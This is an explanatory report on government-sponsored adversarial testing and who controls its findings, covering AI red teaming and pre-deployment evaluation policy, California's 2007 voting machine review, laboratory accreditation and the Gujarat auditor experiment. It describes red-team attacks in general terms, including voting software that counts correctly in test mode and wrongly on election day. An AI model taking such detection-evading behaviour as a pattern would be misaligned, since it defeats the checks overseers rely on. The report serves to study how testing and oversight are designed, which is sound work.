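# Government-Sponsored Adversarial Testing and the Independence of Its Findings

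## What government-sponsored testing is, and what independence means

Government-sponsored adversarial testing means attacking a system with permission, at a government's order or expense, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Governments test their own computer networks this way, as well as the voting machines they approve for elections and, more recently, AI models that private companies build and own. The sponsor is the agency that orders, funds or hosts a test. The system owner is whoever built or controls the system, and the tester is the person or team that attacks it. A finding is a weakness or measured capability that the test established. One agency can be sponsor, owner and tester at once. When different bodies fill these roles, each has its own reasons to welcome a finding or to wish it did not exist.

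### Kinds of test

Adversarial testing is also called red teaming. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the American military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled Soviet behaviour. NIST, the American standards agency, defines a *red team* in its security glossary as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack and show defenders which attacks succeed and what stops them. The method has since spread to AI. For example, crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic tried to get a language model to produce harmful text, and the company published 38,961 of their attacks.

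A penetration test is narrower. The tester tries to get past the security features of a particular application, system or network, and the sponsor decides how much to tell the tester beforehand. *Penetration Testing*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, distinguishes black-box tests, where the tester knows only the target's identity, from white-box tests, where the tester has full documentation and source code. A sponsor might also choose something in between, such as giving the tester an ordinary employee's login to see how far an intruder could get with it.

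Two other arrangements invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. In a bug bounty, they are paid for each valid weakness they report, as in Hack the Pentagon, which the US Defense Department launched in 2016. A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organization's promise not to take legal action against people who look for weaknesses under stated rules and report them, usually without payment. In September 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) ordered federal civilian agencies to publish such policies for their internet-accessible systems.

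AI model evaluation is the broadest of these terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any empirical study of what an AI model or system can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, but much evaluation involves no attacker. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluation, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. For example, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that scores models on data their developers cannot see, so that the test questions do not get into the training data and inflate the scores (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). A pre-deployment test is an evaluation that takes place before a model's public release.

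### The state as owner, buyer or guest

A defence ministry that tests its own networks needs little permission from anyone else. It can fix the weaknesses a tester finds, and it suffers if an enemy finds them first, so it has a strong interest in learning how serious they are. It is more reluctant to publish them, because a published weakness helps attackers and embarrasses the officials responsible. Much of what the public would call a government system may also run on services operated by vendors. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, the model text for the 2020 order, tells agencies to leave out any system or service that a vendor runs unless the vendor has authorised testing.

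Voting machines put the state in a different position, because a manufacturer designs them and public officials approve and buy them. Officials can refuse or withdraw approval, which gives them leverage over the manufacturer, as in California's 2007 review. Their interests in the result conflict, though. They answer to voters for an accurate count, but a serious finding reflects badly on whoever approved the machine and may leave counties short of equipment close to an election.

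A government can both test and regulate products it does not own, as one US agency does with cars. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards.

The state neither owns nor licenses most AI models, and it tests them with their developers' agreement. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research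 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to identify the risks. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but left out other frontier developers.

The state's motives are also more mixed here. The same administration wants to protect the country from AI-enabled attacks, keep its AI industry ahead and give its own national security staff the best models. When a security agency tests a model's hacking ability, it is measuring both a danger and a possible tool. So even a sponsor with no stake in the company may not welcome a damaging finding.

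The boundaries of this last category are unclear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a government without a licensing system can still intervene. Some American states have also begun to legislate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028. An audit requirement falls short of a licence, but it means developers can no longer choose whether to be examined.

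### Why governments sponsor tests, and at what price

Much of this work could happen without the state, and some of it does. Sponsorship gives testers legal protection, access, secret information and money that they struggle to get alone, but all of these come with conditions.

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in the United States, however good the intruder's motives. A disclosure policy removes most of the legal risk for researchers. Under CISA's template, the agency treats good-faith research as authorised and promises not to recommend or pursue legal action. If a third party sues, the agency will make the authorisation known, which helps the researcher but does not stop the suit. The template also bars phishing, physical entry and attacks that overload a network, and requires researchers to stop at once if they come across sensitive data. These rules are sensible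 for strangers testing live systems, but a real attacker would ignore them, so a clean result under the policy is little evidence that an agency can resist phishing.

Access matters most for AI models before release, when outsiders cannot reach them. Governments can obtain this access, but under Executive Order 14409 it comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Testers may also be cautious if their access depends on a company's goodwill. Adan and colleagues draw on the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which people who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. The same pressure could plausibly affect a government institute, but it is hard to observe because it leads testers not to run certain tests.

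Security agencies can test models using secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no company or university can lawfully use, but outsiders cannot check a classified test. Under the 2026 order, the National Security Agency leads a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and its director decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside party able to catch errors. The rules for testing can also be kept secret, along with the results. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework that August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a start date.

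Finally, public funding means that a tester doesn't depend on the system owner for money. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company commissions and pays for its own assessment. But the tester then depends on the government instead. Staff at a testing institute know that a minister can cut its budget or change its reporting line.

### Six questions about independence

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They also require that the evaluator be able to run and repeat the tests and have the institutional continuity to keep testing, two conditions that discussions of bias tend to miss. In a government test the sponsor often supplies the infrastructure, so a tester may be independent of the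 AI company but still depend heavily on the sponsoring ministry.

Independence in this sense is a matter of who controls which decision. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Who pays for the test and supervises the testers? A payer can decline to renew a contract, and a supervisor can ask for changes to a draft.
2. Who picks the testers? An owner with that power can pass over people who were troublesome last time. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors whom the companies select.
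3. Who sets the scope, meaning the systems, kinds of attack and kinds of harm that the rules admit? The test will produce no finding about anything outside it.
4. Who controls access? This includes time, documents, user permissions and, for an AI model, whether testers see its internal workings or only its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends fixing these rights before the work starts, to reduce the risk that a developer restricts access midway.
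5. Who may publish, and when? A tester with a publication right needs nobody's consent. An embargo, a fixed period of silence while the owner repairs the flaw, delays publication without preventing it.
6. Who must act on a finding? The answer is often nobody, and then even an impeccable test may change nothing.

Without government involvement, the AI developer tends to hold most of these powers. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. State backing can transfer some of these decisions to other parties while the developer keeps the rest.

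Nobody pays, supervises or selects a researcher who looks for flaws in a federal website under a policy like CISA's, and she may report anonymously. In money and selection, she is about as independent as a tester can be. But the agency decides which sites she may test and which methods she may use, and she can publish only after giving it a reasonable time to fix the problem. The agency is also responsible for the repair. It promises to confirm the flaw if it can and to be as open as possible about its progress, but the policy template sets no deadline for a fix.

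A government institute can be in a similar position. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international test of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Adan and colleagues report that the Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and the main testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. Kenya thus had a say in the scope, but others set the framework and controlled access. It is unknown whether the institute could have repeated the test alone.

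The same researchers looked for this pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that controlled the design of an evaluation but not its infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers coded it from public records, but the result is a reason not to average the six answers into a score, because dependence on one point can undo freedom on another.

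### Red teaming as reassurance

A test can also fail if nobody has settled what it should cover or what the testers should report. Feffer and colleagues made this criticism of red teaming in 2024, when it had become a popular response to worries about AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump has since rescinded, mentioned red teaming eight times. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, notes that the European Union wrote adversarial testing into its AI Act.

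Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly reported exercises: five that AI companies ran on their own models and one public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They also surveyed 104 research papers. They found little agreement on what red teaming was. Some exercises targeted specific risks, such as those to national security, while others tested for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdsourced testers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Two exercises with expert teams lasted six or seven months.

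Reporting was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made fixes, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked. The paper also described a dilemma over who does the testing. A company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, and an outside team willing to recommend it usually lacks the power to enforce it. The paper argued that red teaming could then become "approval-stamping", a way to calm regulators by saying that a test took place, and that treating it as a cure-all is close to security theatre.

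That charge is somewhat overstated. The paper examined only six cases, none of them a test by a government institute. It relied on public material and conceded that companies may do more in private. A release after repairs can also be the right decision. The paper found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so it criticised the claims people made for red teaming more than the method itself.

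That view also reflects its time, though parts of it still applied in 2025. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) still found AI red teaming short of formal procedures and responsible disclosure. They urged AI testers to borrow from cybersecurity, where red teams work under written rules of engagement. Government bodies have since begun to write guidance, including a draft that NIST opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and the international network's document of July 2026. Both deal with automated evaluation, which may involve no human attacker whose scope and reporting need rules.

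## A complete case: California's 2007 review of voting machines

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State and chief elections officer, hired university scientists to attack voting machines that her office had already certified. Counties buy their own equipment but may use only systems that the Secretary of State has certified. Over several years the state had spent or set aside about $450 million for new equipment, partly because of the Help America Vote Act, which Congress passed after the disputed Florida count of 2000. Each system the scientists tested included both direct-recording machines, which store votes electronically, and optical scanners, which read paper ballots. Software at the county office prepared the ballots and added up the results.

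### The order and the contract

State law requires the Secretary of State to review certified systems periodically and allows her to withdraw approval from any that prove defective or unacceptable. If she does, she must give counties six months' notice. According to ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security*, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had moved the 2008 presidential primary from June to 5 February, so Bowen had until 3 August 2007 to decide.

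Her office published draft criteria in March that relied partly on standards no law required vendors to meet. The office dropped those standards after interested parties commented. The final plan, set out in the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007), used the 2002 federal voting standards, which California law already required for certification.

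The office contracted with the University of California. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the Davis campus, and David Wagner, of Berkeley, led the work. Matt Blaze, who headed one of the teams, gives the total number of researchers as 42 in *California voting systems code review now released* (2007). Document reviewers read the manufacturers' manuals and the reports of earlier tests, and source code reviewers studied the manufacturers' code. Red teams tried to break into actual machines, and a separate team examined accessibility with the help of 45 test voters with various disabilities and language needs. The groups exchanged results so that red teams could test on a machine the weaknesses that reviewers suspected from the code.

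Eight certified systems were due for review, but the scientists tested only three, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Vendors held back four because they did not expect any county to use them after 2007. Election Systems & Software (ES&S) delivered its materials for the eighth, Los Angeles County's InkaVote Plus, too late. Bowen's office had left out a ninth system at the start because time and money were short and its paper ballots allowed a full audit.

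### The rules of attack

The office adopted a federal advisory committee's resolution calling for an open-ended search for vulnerabilities by a team with complete source code, documentation and working machines. The team was to consider well-funded attackers and conspiracies that included the vendor's staff.

*Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, by Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, reproduces the threat model that Bishop's protocol gave the red teams. Insiders could physically reach every component, including the county's election management computer. Outsiders, such as voters, poll workers and observers, had restricted access. The protocol assumed that an attacker knew every detail of the system, because documents leak and a patient person can learn a great deal over the years. An attack counted as a compromise if it could alter critical data, such as audit records, or make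 the system record, count or report votes incorrectly.

Under the most disputed rule, the testers made no assumptions about compensating procedures, meaning the seals, locks, supervision and other precautions that vendors, the state or counties might use to make up for weak technology. Bishop (2007) explains the rule in *Overview of Red Team Reports*: California's 58 counties have their own procedures, and the teams could not study them all. The teams therefore described what an attacker would need to succeed, without estimating how likely that was.

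Bowen defended the rule at a public hearing on 30 July. According to the election activist Emily Levy's notes, *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems* (2007), Bowen compared the scientists to a roofer, who judges a leaking roof without counting the buckets and tarpaulins underneath. An owner who knows the state of the roof can decide whether to patch it, replace it or move house.

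### Five weeks of testing

Bowen's office had planned to start testing in the week of 14 May. The Sequoia red team began on 12 June and stopped on 10 July. Bishop estimated that the red teams had about five weeks overall. The office refused to move the end date of 20 July. Some documents arrived only on 13 July, and one ballot box arrived only on 18 July. The red teams never received some software that would have helped them.

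The code reviewers were also short of time. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007) recorded in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* that they started on 31 May and got the code a week later. They estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, so reading all of the code, which had more than 800,000 lines, would take about 8,000 hours. The eight reviewers concentrated on the parts that mattered most for security, and once they had strong evidence that one kind of tampering was possible, they moved on to another. They did not check that the code they read matched the programs in the counties' machines.

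Bishop complained about the lack of time in his published overview and again at the hearing. He called the results a lower bound, because every team member believed that more time would have turned up other weaknesses. This mattered little for the three systems tested, since the lack of time did not invalidate the attacks that had succeeded. But if the teams had found little in one of the systems, nobody could have told whether it was sound or whether its vendor had merely been slow to hand things over. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought it lucky that the machines were so bad. He warned that next time a vendor might stall for four weeks, and the state might then announce that the vendor's system had survived vigorous testing.

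A study that Ohio commissioned later that year provided some evidence that Bishop was right. Butler, Enck and colleagues describe it in *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems*. (Premier was Diebold's new name.) In nine weeks they found more than 25 new weaknesses in the Hart system, and they were finding them faster at the end than at the beginning. The comparison with California is imperfect, because they could build on California's reports and had code and machines in the same place from the start. Even so, the California teams had clearly not come close to finding all the weaknesses.

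### What the teams found

The red teams defeated the physical and software protections of all three systems. Vigna and colleagues replaced the software inside a Sequoia direct-recording machine with their own version. The machine had a special mode for the accuracy test that officials run before an election, so the altered software could count correctly during the test and wrongly on election day. The team also forged the cards that let voters cast ballots. Blaze and colleagues found that none of the software mechanisms for transmitting results or installing updates could reliably detect or prevent tampering.

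According to Levy's notes of Bishop's testimony, the testers used widely available software to break into a Diebold election server set up as a county would receive it. They also bypassed locks and found that the system did not log every security-related action. On the Hart system, they accessed an undocumented account, replaced software in the voting equipment and, from some distance away, listened to the votes of someone using the audio ballot designed for blind voters. None of the three systems was fully accessible to voters with disabilities, although accessibility was the main reason many counties had bought direct-recording machines.

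Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* quoted the source code teams' finding that one skilled person with temporary access to a single machine could plausibly infect every machine in the polling places, as well as county servers. Blaze was struck by how ordinary the mistakes were, including fixed cryptographic keys and programs that failed to check their inputs. He thought the errors were so elementary that a dishonest vendor would hardly have needed to hide a back door. He could not explain how the systems had passed certification.

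### What the public saw

The teams put the detailed instructions for their attacks in confidential reports and wrote separate versions for the public. At the hearing, an official asked Bishop which attacks would affect more than one machine, and Bishop said he could not answer without discussing the confidential findings.

Bowen's office published the red team and accessibility reports on 27 July, three days before the hearing. It held back the source code reports until 2 August, the day before the deadline, while it checked them for details that might help an attacker. The public therefore had to comment on the review before it could read the most technical part. On 11 September, John Gideon (2007) complained in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* that the documentation reports were still unpublished and that the press office could not say when they would appear.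 The California Secretary of State has since put them on its website, along with the contract, the test protocol and the vendors' comments.

The first two batches of published reports alone came to more than 300 pages, and Blaze believed they were the most detailed published account of how such systems worked. But withholding the rest slowed the later Ohio study. Butler and colleagues saw some confidential appendices about Diebold only in the study's last days and none about Hart, so they spent many hours working out again what earlier testers already knew. They recommended giving future official testers the confidential reports at the start, under a nondisclosure agreement.

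### Were the attacks realistic?

Vendors and county officials said the tests bore no relation to a real election. Steve Weir, who led the association of county election officials, compared them to handing a burglar the keys to your house. A Sequoia executive told the *Sacramento Bee* that the exercise was an "unrealistic worst-case scenario evaluation" by experts with unrestricted access to machines and software (Yamamura, 2007).

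The complaint about inside information is weak, at least for Sequoia. Vigna and colleagues stated that an attacker could carry out every attack in their report without seeing the source code. They had worked from a program extracted from a machine. Machines were also not hard to get. Millican (2007), in *Numerous media outlets publish misleading attacks on decision to limit electronic voting*, quoted Bishop as saying that people had sold them on eBay. Blaze and colleagues added that all Sequoia hardware apparently used the same cryptographic keys. Anyone who obtained one machine, in any state, could therefore extract the secrets that protected elections in every Californian county that used the system.

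The vendors had a better case on procedures. Blaze and colleagues conceded that the practical threat "depends heavily on the physical controls and procedures used in individual counties", which they had not examined. Hart's representative told the hearing that security was a matter of probabilities, and the review included none. Sequoia's representative pointed to parallel testing, in which officials cast trial votes on a few machines under election conditions. Such testing might well expose software that behaves properly only in test mode.

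The code reviewers replied that the existing locks and procedures might be too weak, because their designers seemed to have assumed that the software was much safer than it was. Vigna's team had some direct evidence of this weakness, having easily bypassed the seals fitted by Sequoia's own representatives. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asked in *Electronic Voting Machines* (2007) whom the precautions were meant to stop. Political appointees run most American elections, and a corrupt insider could have money, skill and a strong motive. Bellovin agreed with the vendors that procedures matter, but he strongly suspected that the attacks were practical.

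An earlier examination of the Sequoia system shows why this rule mattered. Vigna and colleagues describe a 2006 assessment that Pacific Design Engineering carried out for Alameda County, which had acquired the system. The company reported several of the same weaknesses, including unchanging encryption keys, but it counted the county's procedures as part of the defence and called the system "inherently secure". The university teams also examined the system more thoroughly and found more weaknesses, so the rule explains only part of the difference. Still, a sponsor who lets testers assume that every precaution works can expect a much more favourable report. California's teams showed that the machines could not protect an election by themselves, but nobody tested whether county staff could have protected it.

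### What Bowen decided

On 3 August Bowen withdrew certification from all three systems and immediately restored it with new conditions. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* carried her announcement. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia direct-recording machines only for early voting and, on election day, to serve voters with disabilities, with one machine per polling place. Officials had to hand-count every ballot cast on these machines. Hart's direct-recording machines were exempt from these limits, although the red team had broken into them too, and Bowen did not explain the difference in her announcement. Optical scanners from all three vendors stayed in use.

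Other conditions applied more widely. Counties had to reinstall the software in every component, block unneeded ports, make their servers more secure and avoid using modems and wireless connections. They also had to seal the equipment, record who handled it and check more ballots by hand when a race was close.

Most of these conditions were compensating procedures like those the testers had set aside. Bowen therefore partly accepted the vendors' argument that procedures could make a weak machine usable, but she made the precautions compulsory and kept two vendors' most vulnerable machines away from most voters. Blaze doubted that this would be enough. He wrote that the flaws lay in the basic design, and that it was unclear whether any practical precautions could provide acceptable security without a redesign. The switch to paper was manageable because, by Bowen's estimate, at least two-thirds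 of voters had already used paper ballots the previous November.

ES&S lost its certification for InkaVote Plus because it had not supplied information, equipment and money in time. atsec, a commercial laboratory, later carried out the *InkaVote Plus Red Team Security Penetration Test* (2007) between 2 and 7 October. The *InkaVote Plus Source Code Review* (2007) concentrated on the functions that Los Angeles used, which did not include counting votes. Bowen approved the system with conditions on 2 January 2008, a month before the primary. The narrower scope made sense for the way the county used the equipment, but the vendor that had missed the deadline faced only six days of attacks, compared with five weeks in the earlier review.

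### Who controlled what

The review was estimated to cost $1.8 million. Federal election money was to cover $760,000 of it, and vendors were to pay half of the roughly $262,000 needed for each system. Hart's representative objected that payment by vendors would taint the outcome. The risk was small because the vendors did not hire the testers and could not refuse to pay. In earlier certification tests, by contrast, vendors had paid for the work and the results had stayed private, as Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues pointed out in *An Experience in Testing the Security of Real-world Electronic Voting Systems*.

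The university assembled the teams, combining voting specialists with security experts who were new to the subject. Their contract gave them some independence from both the state and the vendors. Academics with university posts have less to fear from an unhappy client than a laboratory that depends on repeat business. Bishop publicly criticized the timetable that Bowen's office had set, and the office published the criticism, which is a good sign that the teams used their independence. Vendors could object that some of the testers had already made up their minds. Ariel Feldman, one of the code reviewers, had previously helped show that malicious software could steal votes on another machine.

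Bowen's office chose the scope, which excluded county procedures, any investigation of past elections, and any search for code that a vendor had hidden on purpose. The office also controlled publication. The reviewers had signed nondisclosure agreements, and Blaze could not comment in public until his team's report was out. County officials had little say in any of this, and Weir complained that Bowen had shut them out despite their offer to help.

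Bowen could insist on access because the law allowed her to examine a certified system at any time, charge the vendor for the examination and begin decertification if the vendor refused. Even so, the ballot box did not reach Sacramento before 18 July. ES&S lost its certification for not taking part, but the three vendors that took part late kept theirs on the same terms as if they had been on time.

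Bowen also had the power to act on the findings, and the law set a deadline for doing so. The deadline limited the time for testing, but it also made the results hard to set aside. Acting was easier for her than it would be for some officials, because many of the vendors had signed their certification agreements with her predecessor. The California Secretary of State now requires a source code review and red team testing before certifying any new voting system.

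## Deciding who commissions, pays for and supervises the test

In California's 2007 review, vendors had to pay half the cost of testing their voting machines but could not choose the testers. A government can divide payment for a test and control over it in several ways. It can let the system owner hire a state-accredited laboratory. An agency can run the test from its own budget. The legislature can create a testing office by law and require it to report to both the legislature and its own ministry. An official body can also assign testers at random and pay them from a central fund.

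### Laboratories that vendors pay

Accredited laboratories suit a government that has many products to approve and little money. The vendor pays for the test and has good reason to submit its product promptly, because it cannot sell without a certificate. The government only has to check the laboratories. But vendors can choose which laboratory to use, so one known for rejecting products may run short of clients.

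American voting machines went through this kind of testing for years. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the biggest software laboratory was Ciber, a Colorado company that had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. An association of state election directors originally authorised the laboratories, but the federal Election Assistance Commission began its own accreditation programme in July 2006. Freeman (2006) spent six days in Huntsville, Alabama, assessing Ciber and a second laboratory, Wyle, for the commission, and reported on them in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*.

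The commission found that Ciber was not following its quality-control procedures and could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests. It withheld accreditation, which temporarily barred Ciber from approving new machines. The public learned of this only after the midterm elections, when the *New York Times* published *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) on 4 January 2007.

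Local election officials had not known either. According to InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab*, the commission still allowed Ciber to certify software patches, including fixes for problems that arose before the midterms. Officials in California and other states also relied on a Ciber report that dismissed computer experts' warnings about security flaws.

The case is weaker evidence against vendor payment than it looks. The commission found missing records, but nobody showed that Ciber had passed a bad machine to please a client. Public money did not make Ciber more careful either. New York State hired the company in 2005, under a $3 million contract, to test machines that the state was thinking of buying. But the state also paid other analysts to check Ciber's work, and they criticised its test plans. IT World Canada reported that the state eventually told the company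 to stop.

The commission's silence is harder to excuse. Supervising the laboratories was part of its job, and it had done that part well. But announcing the result would have cast doubt on machines that millions of people were about to use, and the commission had no evidence that any particular machine was faulty. A supervisor in that position has a motive to keep quiet even if it takes no money from anyone it supervises. A government that relies on accredited laboratories can reduce the problem by requiring the accrediting body to publish every refusal or suspension within a few days.

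The Election Assistance Commission (2007) assessed Ciber again in December 2006 and was still corresponding with the company about its application in late January. The interim programme closed in February, and in June the commission told state officials that it had ended the application because Ciber had failed to report a change in key laboratory staff. Government Technology's *CIBER Granted Voting System Testing Accreditation* reported that Ciber later won accreditation under the permanent programme, which NIST helps to run, and became one of five approved laboratories.

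### The experiment in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on who should hire and pay an examiner comes from audits of factory pollution. In Gujarat, India, certain plants that could pollute heavily must submit an audit every year, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose that half at random and followed both groups for two years.

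The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of an audit. Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees, too little to cover all the required measurements.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
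- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants outside the reform. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found on their return visits that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%.

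Many auditing firms worked both for plants in the reform and for plants outside it, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants in the reform. The reform is therefore unlikely to have simply attracted more honest firms.

Plants in the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's pattern of punishment. The regulator seldom threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant was slightly over a limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants outside the reform.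 When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reform got all the changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. The researchers doubted that higher pay would have achieved much without the back-checks, because auditors could have kept the money or passed it back to the plants. They also warned that the results might not hold in other industries and might fade if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

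### What carries over to security testing

Before the experiment, Gujarat already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certificates for filing false reports. These safeguards did not work well while the plants chose and paid the auditors. A government that accredits security laboratories but lets vendors choose among them has much the same system and should expect some of the same problems. The experiment also suggests that replacing the auditors matters less than changing who hires them and whether anyone checks their work.

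Back-checks are much harder to copy in security testing. A second reading from the same chimney a few days later shows fairly well whether the first was reported honestly. But a security tester who reports no weaknesses may have worked hard and missed them, so a second team that finds new ones, as Ohio's researchers did after California's review, has not shown that the first team hid anything. A sponsor could instead plant a few known flaws in a test copy of the system and see whether the testers report them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for contracts of this kind, in which the person paying secretly changes something and checks whether the report mentions it. Planted flaws would expose a tester who did almost nothing, but they would be less useful for detecting one who found only the easy problems.

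A flat fee also suits adversarial testing less well than it suited the Gujarat audits. Auditors there had a set list of pollutants to measure, so the fee could cover the whole job. The search for unknown weaknesses has no natural end, so a tester paid a flat fee can save money by stopping early. A sponsor would need to specify a minimum amount of work, and even then it would be paying for time spent, whatever the tester found.

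Random assignment works best with a large pool of testers. Duflo and colleagues could draw on 42 auditing firms in the first year of their study. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and few teams outside those companies can test them thoroughly, so a random draw would often produce the same names. Testers also need time to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of work, as it does for accountants learning a client's books, but a longer assignment gives the tester and the system's owner more time to become friendly.

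Finally, a pool's independence depends on who runs it. In Gujarat the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them with money raised for the study, and they had no interest in making the plants look clean. A defence ministry testing its own networks would need to have an outsider run the pool, or it would still be choosing its own examiners. A pool therefore makes most sense for large numbers of similar products, such as voting machines or medical devices, which private companies make and a separate authority approves. It would help less with a single ministry or a handful of AI models.

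### A testing centre on an agency's budget

An agency with its own testers can keep specialists on staff, build its own tools and test the same developer's products year after year. But its work depends on the government, and that arrangement can be unstable, as it has been at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. In June 2025, under President Trump, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI.

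The name changes dropped "safety" in favour of "standards" and "innovation", but testing remained part of the centre's work. Its main tasks in July 2026 were to develop technical standards and methods for testing models and to assess cybersecurity risks, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026). Its parent agency, NIST, has also adopted the new vocabulary, but the agency's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) still lists testing and evaluation among its activities.

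The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. OpenAI, whose models the centre examines, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company might want a more competent tester, or it might not see the centre as a threat. With so little money, the centre can test fewer models and is more vulnerable if it loses political favour.

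The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns took the post in April 2026 and left within a week. Сизов relates that unnamed sources told the *Washington Post* the administration had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and no reason was made public. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

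The Associated Press also reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It instead issued a statement that mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which has four leaders and no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

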